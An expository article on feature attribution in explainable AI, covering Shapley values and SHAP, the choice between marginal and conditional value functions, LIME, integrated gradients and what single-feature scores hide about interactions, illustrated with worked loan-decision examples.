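# Feature attribution as explanation: Shapley values, interaction indices and what users need from them

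## What does it mean to explain one prediction by scoring its inputs?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score for its part in the result. The score is positive if the input raised the result and negative if it lowered it. The method belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people, and over the last decade it has become one of the most common kinds of explanation in that field.

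A model here is a function fitted to past examples. It takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a number, called the prediction. A lender's model might take in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return the probability that the applicant will repay. In a text, the features are usually words. In a photograph, they are usually patches of neighbouring pixels, because a score for one pixel would mean little.

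Suppose a lender grants loans when the predicted probability of repayment is at least 0.75, and one applicant comes out at 0.58. An attribution for her refusal could look like this (the numbers are invented):

```
Base value                                           0.80
Debt relative to income     ███████████████|        −0.15
Missed payment last year        ███████████|        −0.11
Short time in current job              ████|        −0.04
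Income                                     |██████  +0.06
Savings                                    |██      +0.02
Prediction                                           0.58
```

The base value is the model's output before any of the applicant's features count as known. Here it is simply the average prediction over all applicants. The scores start from there and add up to the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$$

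where $f(x)$ is the prediction for applicant $x$, $\phi_0$ is the base value and $\phi_1$ to $\phi_M$ are the scores of the $M$ features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, opened with a chart of much the same kind, for a woman aboard the Titanic. About 32% of passengers survived, and the model gave her a 67% chance. Her sex accounted for the whole of the increase, while her third-class ticket and, slightly, her being an adult counted against her.

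The scores in the chart depend on a choice as well as on the model. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so whoever computes the scores must decide what output to expect when only some features are known. Researchers call a set of known features a coalition, and the rule that gives each coalition its expected output the value function. If the lender measured the scores from the average prediction for approved applicants, which might be 0.88, the five bars would have to add up to −0.30 instead of −0.22. Their sizes would change, and perhaps their order, even though the model and the applicant had stayed the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and that anyone who reports scores should report the assumptions with them.

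In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint enterprise, under which each member receives the average of what they add across all the orders in which the members could join. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied this rule to predictions in 2010, with feature values in place of members. Earlier general methods had blanked out one feature at a time, and they failed where features could stand in for each other. If either of two facts is enough for a result and both are true, removing one changes nothing, so each gets a score of zero. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all produce a sum of the form above, and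 that Shapley's rule is the only way to set the scores in that sum that meets three conditions they thought desirable. They called their version SHAP.

### One case, and a model that already exists

The bar chart concerns one applicant. Debt heads her list, but it may matter little for most other people, and a feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may be missing from her chart. Explanations of a single case are called "local", and descriptions of a whole model are called "global". A regulator who asks how much weight a lender's model gives to yearly income in general is asking a global question, which no single chart can answer. A collection of charts can help, and Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explaining a small, varied set of cases so that a person with limited patience gets some view of the whole model.

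Attribution also explains an existing model without changing it. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to need no separate explanation. Lundberg and Lee grant that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For example, a scorecard that adds and subtracts points already shows how much each input contributed. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees can't be read this way, so a second algorithm has to work out the scores afterwards, or "post hoc". In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) find it somewhat ironic that the remedy for one complicated system is to add another.

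The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for using simple models because their explanations are more faithful by design. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that the claim to be "inherently interpretable" needs checking. Their example is attention, the weights that some language models place on the words they process. Several researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation before others' tests cast doubt on them. A simple model can also be too large to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that nobody can take in a linear model's prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight is visible. The case for simple models is therefore strongest where a short one predicts about as well as a complex one.

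### Three readers

What the chart should contain depends on who reads it. A developer reads attributions to find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using twenty photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it in effect learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model, and twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with the patches that had driven each prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from seeing the pictures a second time, and the fault was easy to see in a picture. Still, developers hope to find faults like this one, where the model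 relies on something that will not hold outside the training data.

A professional who decides cases with a model's help usually cannot change the model, so she has to decide whether to follow it in each case. Ribeiro and colleagues imagine a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu, listing sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor knows things about flu and about the patient that the model does not, and she can check the list against that knowledge. An attribution is useful to her if it shows her when to overrule the prediction. If it only makes her more comfortable with every prediction, it does harm whenever the model is wrong.

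Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, separates three things that an explanation might give a refused borrower: an understanding of the result, grounds for contesting it, and a way of getting a different result next time. One attribution can serve some of these purposes much better than others. In Górski's example, an applicant learns that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection. This is useless as advice, since nobody can become younger, but it could be very useful as grounds for an age discrimination complaint. *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what people without AI expertise want to know about automated decisions, starts from the observation that current explanations rarely meet the needs of those affected, or of experts in the field where the system is used.

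*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) (2024)*, a survey of empirical studies, adds business owners and regulators to the list of readers. Business owners want to know what a system can do and whether it complies with the rules, and regulators audit it. Such lists can mislead, because people's needs also change with the task. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI) (2021)* points out that someone in any of these groups may at some point want to check a model for bias. But the groups differ enough to place conflicting demands on the design of an explanation. Interviews in *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom? (2021)* suggest that the closer people work with a model, the more accurate an explanation they need. Decision-makers and subject experts were in the hardest position because they needed explanations that were both accurate and easy to understand,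 and they often lacked basic knowledge of AI.

### Faithful, useful, justified

A lender who hands an applicant the bar chart to explain a refusal is making three claims at once: that the scores reflect what the model did, that they help the applicant, and that the refusal was right.

Faithfulness is how well the scores match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Usefulness is the extent to which an explanation helps somebody do something, such as spot a fault, overrule a bad prediction or appeal. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US standards institute NIST, makes similar distinctions. It requires that recipients understand an explanation and,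 separately, that the explanation correctly reflect the system's process. It distinguishes both requirements from whether the system's decision was correct.

It is easy to have one of these without the others. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People who use it would do better at their task, because they would learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation. Yet the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The example is extreme, but it shows that people's improved performance does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

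Faithful scores can also be useless. Martens and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant who receives a list of the hundred most important features. Even if every score is exact, the list omits the one fact she could have used, which is that she would have got the loan if her income had been $200 higher.

An explanation that is convincing but false may be the worst kind. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and reasons that the judge takes to be the model's own. If those reasons are plausible but not the model's, the judge will rely on reasoning that never took place, with legal consequences for the defendant.

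Whether the refusal was right is a separate question, and "right" can mean either that the applicant would have defaulted or that the lender had acceptable grounds for refusing her. A lender that refuses an applicant because of her age may be correct that she would default and still lack acceptable grounds, while a scrupulous lender will sometimes refuse someone who would have repaid. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence (2017)*, a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Górski argues that a refused borrower is owed the legal and factual reasons for the refusal as well as a technical account of the model. An attribution cannot supply those legal and factual reasons by itself, but it can show that they are missing. In the husky experiment, for example, the attribution accurately showed that the model relied on snow, which was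 a bad reason for its prediction.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves out part of what the model does, so Jacovi and Goldberg think it sensible to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given use. The central issue for the whole method is therefore whether scores that track the model more closely also help people more. If they often don't, making the scores more faithful will not be enough.

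### Scores and causes

Even a perfectly faithful attribution describes only a model, which records patterns in data. Martens and colleagues distinguish two questions an applicant might ask: why did the system deny me credit, and why am I not creditworthy? The bar chart helps answer the first. If the applicant pays off her debts, she changes an input, and the prediction will probably rise. Whether she would then be more likely to repay depends on her circumstances, for which the model may have learned only a proxy.

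*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues, uses simulated data so that the true causes are known. A model predicts which customers will renew a subscription, and its SHAP scores show that customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes renewal slightly less likely. The pattern arises because customers who need the product use it more, so they encounter more bugs and are more willing to report them. The scores are fine as a description of the model, and a finance department could rely on its forecast, but a manager who treated the scores as advice would wrongly conclude that more bugs would increase renewals.

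Here the trouble comes from something the model could not see, the customer's need. But a complete set of features is no protection. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, take a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified world the glucose reading $G$ follows

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for a diabetic and 0 for anyone else, and $U$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no influence on who does. Take a reading of 125. After a breakfast with $C = 100$, the food alone accounts for it, and diabetes is very unlikely. After a breakfast with $C = 20$, the food accounts for only 93, and the probability of diabetes comes to about 95%. A good predictor must therefore lower its estimate when breakfast was large, and the Shapley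 values duly give high carbohydrate intake a negative score. Read as medicine, the chart recommends a big breakfast against diabetes.

Martin and Haufe conclude that such scores are unsuitable for checking models or making discoveries unless one adds knowledge of what causes what. Their own variant uses that knowledge and gives breakfast a score of zero. That score is right for a question about diabetes but wrong for a developer who wants to know whether the predictor uses breakfast, because it does.

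## How does a Shapley value divide a prediction among features?

With only three features, Shapley's average over all orders is easy to work out by hand. Suppose a lender's model predicts an applicant's risk of default, so that a positive score now counts against her. The base value is 10%. She has missed a payment, her card balance is high, and she has been in her job only a short time. Known alone, the missed payment adds 10 percentage points, the high balance adds nothing and the short job tenure adds 12. The missed payment and the high balance together add 20 more. (These numbers are invented too.) The value function, written $v$, is then a list of eight expected outputs:

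| Known features | Expected risk of default |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Missed payment | 20% |
| High balance | 10% |
| Short tenure | 22% |
| Missed payment, high balance | 40% |
| Missed payment, short tenure | 32% |
| High balance, short tenure | 22% |
| All three | 52% |

How much the missed payment contributes depends on when it comes in. If it comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%. If it comes after the high balance, it raises the risk from 10% to 40%. There is no obvious reason to prefer one of these figures, so Shapley's rule goes through all six orders and takes the average:

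| Order | Missed payment | High balance | Short tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, balance, tenure | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Payment, tenure, balance | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Balance, payment, tenure | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| Balance, tenure, payment | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| Tenure, payment, balance | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Tenure, balance, payment | 30 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 20 | 10 | 12 |

The Shapley values are 20, 10 and 12, which add up to the 42 points between the base value and the prediction. The high balance gets 10 points even though it changes nothing by itself, because in half of the orders it follows the missed payment and adds 20. A reader who saw only the three values could not tell that those 10 points came from its combination with the missed payment.

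The general formula for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $M$ features and $S$ runs over every coalition that leaves out $i$. The square bracket is the feature's marginal contribution, meaning the change in the expected output when $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$: there are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before it, $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it, and $M!$ orders in all. For the missed payment the formula gives

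$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 30 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 10 + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 30 = 20$$

Every further feature doubles the number of coalitions. Thirty features have more than a billion, so software usually estimates the scores.

### Four axioms and one rule

An average over orders is a reasonable way to divide 42 points, but so are several others. Shapley's rule owes much of its standing to a proof that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

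- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. ("Player" is the game-theoretic word for a member of the joint enterprise.)

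The proof that the axioms allow only one set of scores starts with a value function that equals $c$ when every member of some group of features is known, and zero otherwise. Features outside the group are null players, so they get zero. Those inside it are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores, and by efficiency these scores add up to $c$. Each member therefore gets $c$ divided by the size of the group. Any value function is a base value plus a sum of such functions, one for each group of features, each with its own $c$, which can be positive, negative or zero. Additivity then fixes the scores for the whole function.

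The loan example has three nonzero pieces: 10 points for the missed payment, 12 for the short tenure, and 20 for the missed payment and high balance together. The missed payment and high balance split the 20 equally, so the missed payment gets 20 in total, the high balance gets 10, and the short tenure gets 12. These are the same values as before, calculated without listing any orders.

Dropping any one axiom allows rules other than the Shapley value. Without symmetry, the lender could always add the features in one fixed order and report 10, 20 and 12. Without efficiency, it could report what each feature adds alone (10, 0 and 12) and leave 20 points unassigned. Without the null player axiom, it could divide the 42 points equally among all the boxes on the application form, including those the model ignores. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give a rule that breaks only additivity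 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Null players get zero and the others get equal shares, so each feature in the loan example would get 14 points.

Additivity is the axiom most open to doubt. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls it "not nearly so innocent as the other two", because adding two games often means little. Machine learning provides at least a practical argument for it, since many models average the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. It would be odd if a feature's score for the whole model were not the average of its scores for the individual trees.

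Lundberg and Lee's conditions for SHAP differ slightly from Shapley's. Their "local accuracy" is efficiency, and "missingness" gives zero to features missing from the input. "Consistency" means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. Together with symmetry, these conditions uniquely determine the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee held that symmetry was redundant, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) give a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Scores computed by adding the features in one fixed order also meet all three conditions. For a product of three features that each equal 1 in the input being explained but are nearly always 0 elsewhere, the last feature in the order gets all the credit, while the Shapley values are a third each.

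### What "absent" can mean

The axioms apply to a value function that already exists. Partners in a business can stay away, so one can ask what the rest would earn. Features cannot be left out of a model in this way, so somebody has to construct the list of expected outputs from the model and the data. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) calls this "a critical first step". One older method trains a separate model on every subset of the features. With ten features, that means 1,024 models, only one of which the lender uses.

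The usual approach keeps the lender's model and fills in the absent features with values from elsewhere. Below, $x_S$ stands for the applicant's values for the known features, and $\bar{S}$ for the absent features.

A fixed baseline takes the missing values from a single reference case $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$$

The reference might be a typical approved applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the freedom to choose the reference useful. If the reference applicant is the same age as the refused applicant, age gets a score of zero and the points go to things she could change. But someone must choose the reference, often with no compelling reason to prefer one choice, and the reader must keep it in mind. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers the average output as a starting point because a single reference case can be arbitrary.

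The marginal rule draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\bigr]$$

When only the applicant's short tenure is known, the lender keeps that value, fills in the payment record and card balance from one past applicant at a time, and averages the model's outputs.

The conditional rule draws only values that go with the known features:

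$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here the lender averages over past applicants who had equally short tenure. If people new to their jobs tend to be young and have low balances, low balances will appear more often than under the marginal rule.

These three rules have variants. The marginal rule, for instance, can draw all the absent values from one past case or draw each from a different case. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, two features are both 0 or both 1, equally often, and the model multiplies them. Drawing both values from one case gives a base value of 0.5, and drawing them from different cases gives 0.25. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) lists more variants, including values drawn evenly from the whole possible range and values from cases that the model scored differently, and compares eight versions in a study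 with fraud analysts. Researchers also use the names inconsistently. Many call the marginal rule "interventional", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses that word for draws that follow the causes and effects among the features.

The marginal and conditional rules can divide a prediction very differently when one feature is a copy of another. Suppose a model uses only $x_1$, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and $x_2$ equals $x_1$ throughout the data. Both features have a mean of 0, and the case to explain has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. The base value is 0 and the prediction is 1, so the two features' attributions must sum to 1.

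| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The columns differ only where $x_2$ alone is known. Under the marginal rule, the model receives random values of $x_1$, which average 0. Under the conditional rule, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so whichever feature comes first is credited with the whole point, and each comes first in half of the orders.

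Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the same example with slightly different numbers to explain why the conditional rule gives $x_2$ half the credit even though the model does not use it. Shapley values always give zero to a null player, meaning a feature that never changes the value function when it is added. In the conditional column, $x_2$ does change it. The guarantee people usually expect, that a feature the model does not use will score zero, therefore depends on the value function as well as on Shapley's rule. Sundararajan and Najmi go further and say that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result meaningless. That is a little strong, since the result still fixes the scores once a value function is chosen, but it does not help in choosing one.

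Lundberg and Lee, whose SHAP software is the most widely used, defined SHAP values by the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they assumed that the features were independent of one another. Under that assumption the marginal rule gives the same answer, but with real data the two rules generally give different answers. Kumar and colleagues classified the main methods by the value function each is presented as using and the one it computes. They found that Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, is presented as using the conditional value function but computes something close to the marginal one.

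### True to the model or true to the data?

The dispute takes its usual name from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). Marginal scores are true to the model because they credit only the features it uses, while conditional scores are true to the data because they reflect which feature values occur together.

Janzing and colleagues make the best argument for the marginal rule. A program's inputs cause its output, they argue, so to find out what one input does, one should set it and leave the others as they were. Averaging over the others then gives exactly the marginal rule. An applicant's real card balance may depend on job tenure, income and much else, but the program responds only to the numbers in its input fields. The marginal rule therefore requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer. On this view, Lundberg and Lee should have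 defined SHAP by the marginal rule, which they used only as a shortcut, and researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better conditional averages were making it worse.

Conditional scores can also mislead in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a fairness audit of a model that ignores a certain feature, as required. Conditional scores may still give that feature a large share, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model used it. Sundararajan and Najmi also trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, but the conditional rule gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

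They also found that taking the conditional averages directly from the training data can give every feature the same score. If none of a patient's values occurs anywhere else in the data, then once one feature is known, the only matching record is the patient's own. The first feature in each order therefore gets all the credit, and each feature comes first equally often. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Counting near matches as matches helps, but nobody knows how near they should be. This is an objection to one way of estimating conditional averages, and there are better ways, but each requires its own assumptions about how the features are related.

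The case for the conditional rule starts from the unrealistic inputs that the marginal rule can create. Combining one applicant's age with another's job tenure may well produce a 25-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Kumar and colleagues give an example where nearly every such input is impossible, because the model's third feature is always the product of the other two and changing one feature alone breaks that relationship. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs for them depend largely on how it happens to extrapolate, and those outputs affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others, who deliberately built models that discriminated illegally against real applicants but gave fair outputs on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP uses, so the scores did not reveal the discrimination.

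Marginal scores are "true to the model" in a weaker sense than the phrase suggests, because they partly reflect how the model behaves on cases that will never come up. Janzing's argument still holds, since the model does respond to its inputs that way, but users may not want to know about those responses.

Chen and colleagues tested each rule on the kind of task that should suit it. For the marginal rule they used loan data from the lending site LendingClub and a simple model of default. They ranked each applicant's features by score, then set up to ten of them to the average value, one after another, to see how quickly the predicted odds of default fell. The marginal ranking did far better than the conditional one. It could hardly have done otherwise. In a linear model the marginal score of a feature is

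$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average, and setting the feature to its average changes the model's linear output by precisely this amount. The test illustrates the point without adding much evidence for it.

Chen and colleagues tested the conditional rule on gene-activity measurements from patients with a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended on those 40 plus some noise. They then fitted a model that uses as few genes as possible. When several genes rise and fall together, such a model tends to keep one and drop the others, and the one it keeps may not be among the 40. Conditional scores spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by these scores recovered more of the 40. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further experiments, who cares little which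 ones a particular model kept.

Although the task was chosen to favour the conditional rule, the marginal rule recovered the true genes about as well when the model itself shared weight among related genes. Fitting that model took seconds on a laptop, whereas the conditional calculation had taken six hours.

The conditional rule may be most useful in audits for hidden proxies. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from health-survey records of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but leaving out body mass index. The marginal rule gave body mass index no credit, while the conditional rule gave it some because it is correlated with the other features. Similarly, if a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps a postcode that stands in for it, conditional scores could reveal the connection, though Chen and colleagues add that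 ordinary correlation checks can do so too. Sundararajan and Najmi's fairness example treats the same behaviour as a fault, because their auditor wants to know whether the model uses a feature rather than whether its predictions track that feature.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The marginal rule needs inputs that cannot occur. The conditional rule needs a second model of how the features are related, and its scores also depend on which features are listed. Suppose the conditional rule produced the loan figures above, and the lender's records turn out to hold the card balance twice, in dollars and in cents. The predictions don't change, but the missed payment's score rises from 20 points to 23.3, and the balance's score falls by a third, from 10 to 6.7, split equally between its two entries. One proposed repair uses only orders in which causes come before their effects,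 so that a copy gets no credit. It works only if somebody knows what causes what, as with the breakfast and the blood test.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application, but they favour the marginal rule for most uses of explainable AI because the aim is to explain the model. That seems right for a refused borrower who asks what the lender's program did with her form. For questions about the world, or about what a prediction reveals, the conditional rule at least addresses the right question. The two rules are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, and in lenders' data they rarely are. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* and *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* both look for a compromise between the two rules, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*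 (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

Some objections to Shapley values remain even when features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, each with a mean of 0. If one is 50 and the other is 0.02, the prediction is 1 and each feature gets a score of 0.5. Kumar and colleagues show that the two features in any such product get equal scores, whatever their values. An equal split is defensible, since the product averages zero unless both features are known, but users can't tell from it which feature to change. Their other example has a single feature and the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, whose average output is 0 when $x$ follows a standard normal distribution. A person at $x = 1$ gets the highest possible output, 2, so her feature's score is +2. She might well think that a higher $x$ would raise her output further, but any change to $x$ would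 lower it.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) uses a logical definition of relevance. Roughly, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The paper constructs functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero Shapley value while a relevant one gets zero. It calculates the values exactly, so estimation error does not explain the mismatch. Whether this makes the scores wrong depends on whether a reader wants to know which features guarantee the prediction or which ones move its average, and a bar chart of the scores does not show which question they answer.

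### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, takes a different route to a list of scores. It switches off random parts of the case, such as words in a text or patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each altered copy. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores. In symbols, LIME picks the simple model $g$ that minimises

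$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the original $x$, and $z'$ lists the parts left on in that copy. $D$ measures how far $z$ is from $x$, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. $\Omega$ penalises complicated explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features.

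Its main weakness is that it doesn't specify how near a point must be to count as "near". For example, suppose we fit a straight line to the function $f(x) = x^3 - x$ around $x = 0$, with equal weight on every point in an interval centered there. The slope of the best-fitting line depends on the interval: it is about −1 over a very narrow interval, +1.4 between −2 and 2, and zero between about −1.29 and 1.29, which makes the feature seem not to matter.

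In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that something similar can happen to LIME even when the model is linear. They studied the version for tables of numbers, which cuts each feature into ranges, normally four with equal numbers of cases, so that an explanation refers to "income between these two values" instead of "income". For a linear model, LIME's coefficients are on average proportional to the model's own weights, but for some bandwidths an important feature's coefficient drops to zero and the feature disappears from the explanation. In a second paper on the default software, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), they confirmed that features the model ignores get zero, apart from sampling noise, and showed that an explanation depends only on which ranges a case falls into. Two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar can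 therefore get completely different explanations if a boundary runs between them, while much larger differences within a range have no effect. They also found artefacts that could mislead users when the model is built from decision trees.

LIME's scores also vary from run to run because the altered copies are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts this sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if a model curves sharply even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, and they suggested reporting how well the line fits. Even when the fit is good, LIME cannot reveal some kinds of behaviour. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the tone of the whole picture, which switching patches on and off cannot show. LIME's scores also need not add up to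 the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that the same regression computes Shapley values if the weights are chosen in one particular way, but LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and don't produce Shapley values.

### Integrated gradients

In a neural network, one can also score each feature by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as that feature changes. But the gradient can be zero for a feature that is entirely responsible for the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason that the output is 1.

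Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the actual input, adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. The scores always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. A feature the network ignores gets a score of zero, and two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if they are built differently.

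Integrated gradients is closely related to Shapley values with a fixed baseline. Shapley's rule switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all orders, whereas integrated gradients moves all the features together along a straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the line. Shapley's rule attributes half to each feature, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it is "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer.

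Axioms do not settle the choice between the two methods, because each is the only method that satisfies a certain list of axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi show that the lists differ in one condition. The list for integrated gradients includes "proportionality", which says that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores must be in proportion to the features. For the cube of $x_1 + x_2$ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Shapley's rule gives 170 and 46. The list for Shapley's rule instead includes "demand monotonicity", which says that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must never lower its score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds more lists that only integrated gradients satisfies. Integrated gradients also has a practical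 advantage for images. With a black baseline, its straight-line path passes through dimmer versions of the photograph, whereas Shapley's rule creates patchworks of original and black pixels. But integrated gradients needs gradients, so it does not work for collections of decision trees, which many lenders use.

The baseline is its main weakness. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image for object recognition. But the formula multiplies each score by the distance between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline, any black pixel gets a score of zero. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) shows this on ordinary photographs. The problem could be dangerous in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020)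 points out that dark colour is strongly associated with melanoma, and that a black baseline would give almost no credit to the dark lesion a doctor most needs to look at.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) measured how much the choice of baseline matters on 500 photographs, using a faithfulness score on which higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with one of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The score nearly doubled when only the baseline changed. The paper proposes a rival method, whose scores varied much less. Another remedy is to average over many baselines drawn from the data, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* calls expected gradients. No single colour is then invisible, but the attributions depend on which pictures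 supply the baselines.

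## What do single-feature scores hide, and what do interaction indices add?

In the loan example, 10 of the missed payment's 20 points and all 10 of the high balance's points come from the combination of the two. A bar chart of the scores would look the same if each feature worked separately.

A model whose features don't interact could produce the same chart. Suppose a second lender's model adds 20 points for a missed payment, 10 for a high balance and 12 for a short tenure, regardless of the applicant's other features. Her Shapley values are again 20, 10 and 12. If both lenders fill in absent features from the same reference applicant, and she pays her balance down to that applicant's level, the first lender's prediction falls from 52% to 32% and the second's only to 42%, but she can't tell from the chart which lender she is dealing with.

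*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows that one can never tell from Shapley values alone whether a model consists of separate effects or complicated combinations. A feature can even score zero while taking part in several combinations. If a high balance added 20 points together with a missed payment and took away 20 together with a short tenure, its half of each effect would be +10 and −10, and the two would cancel.

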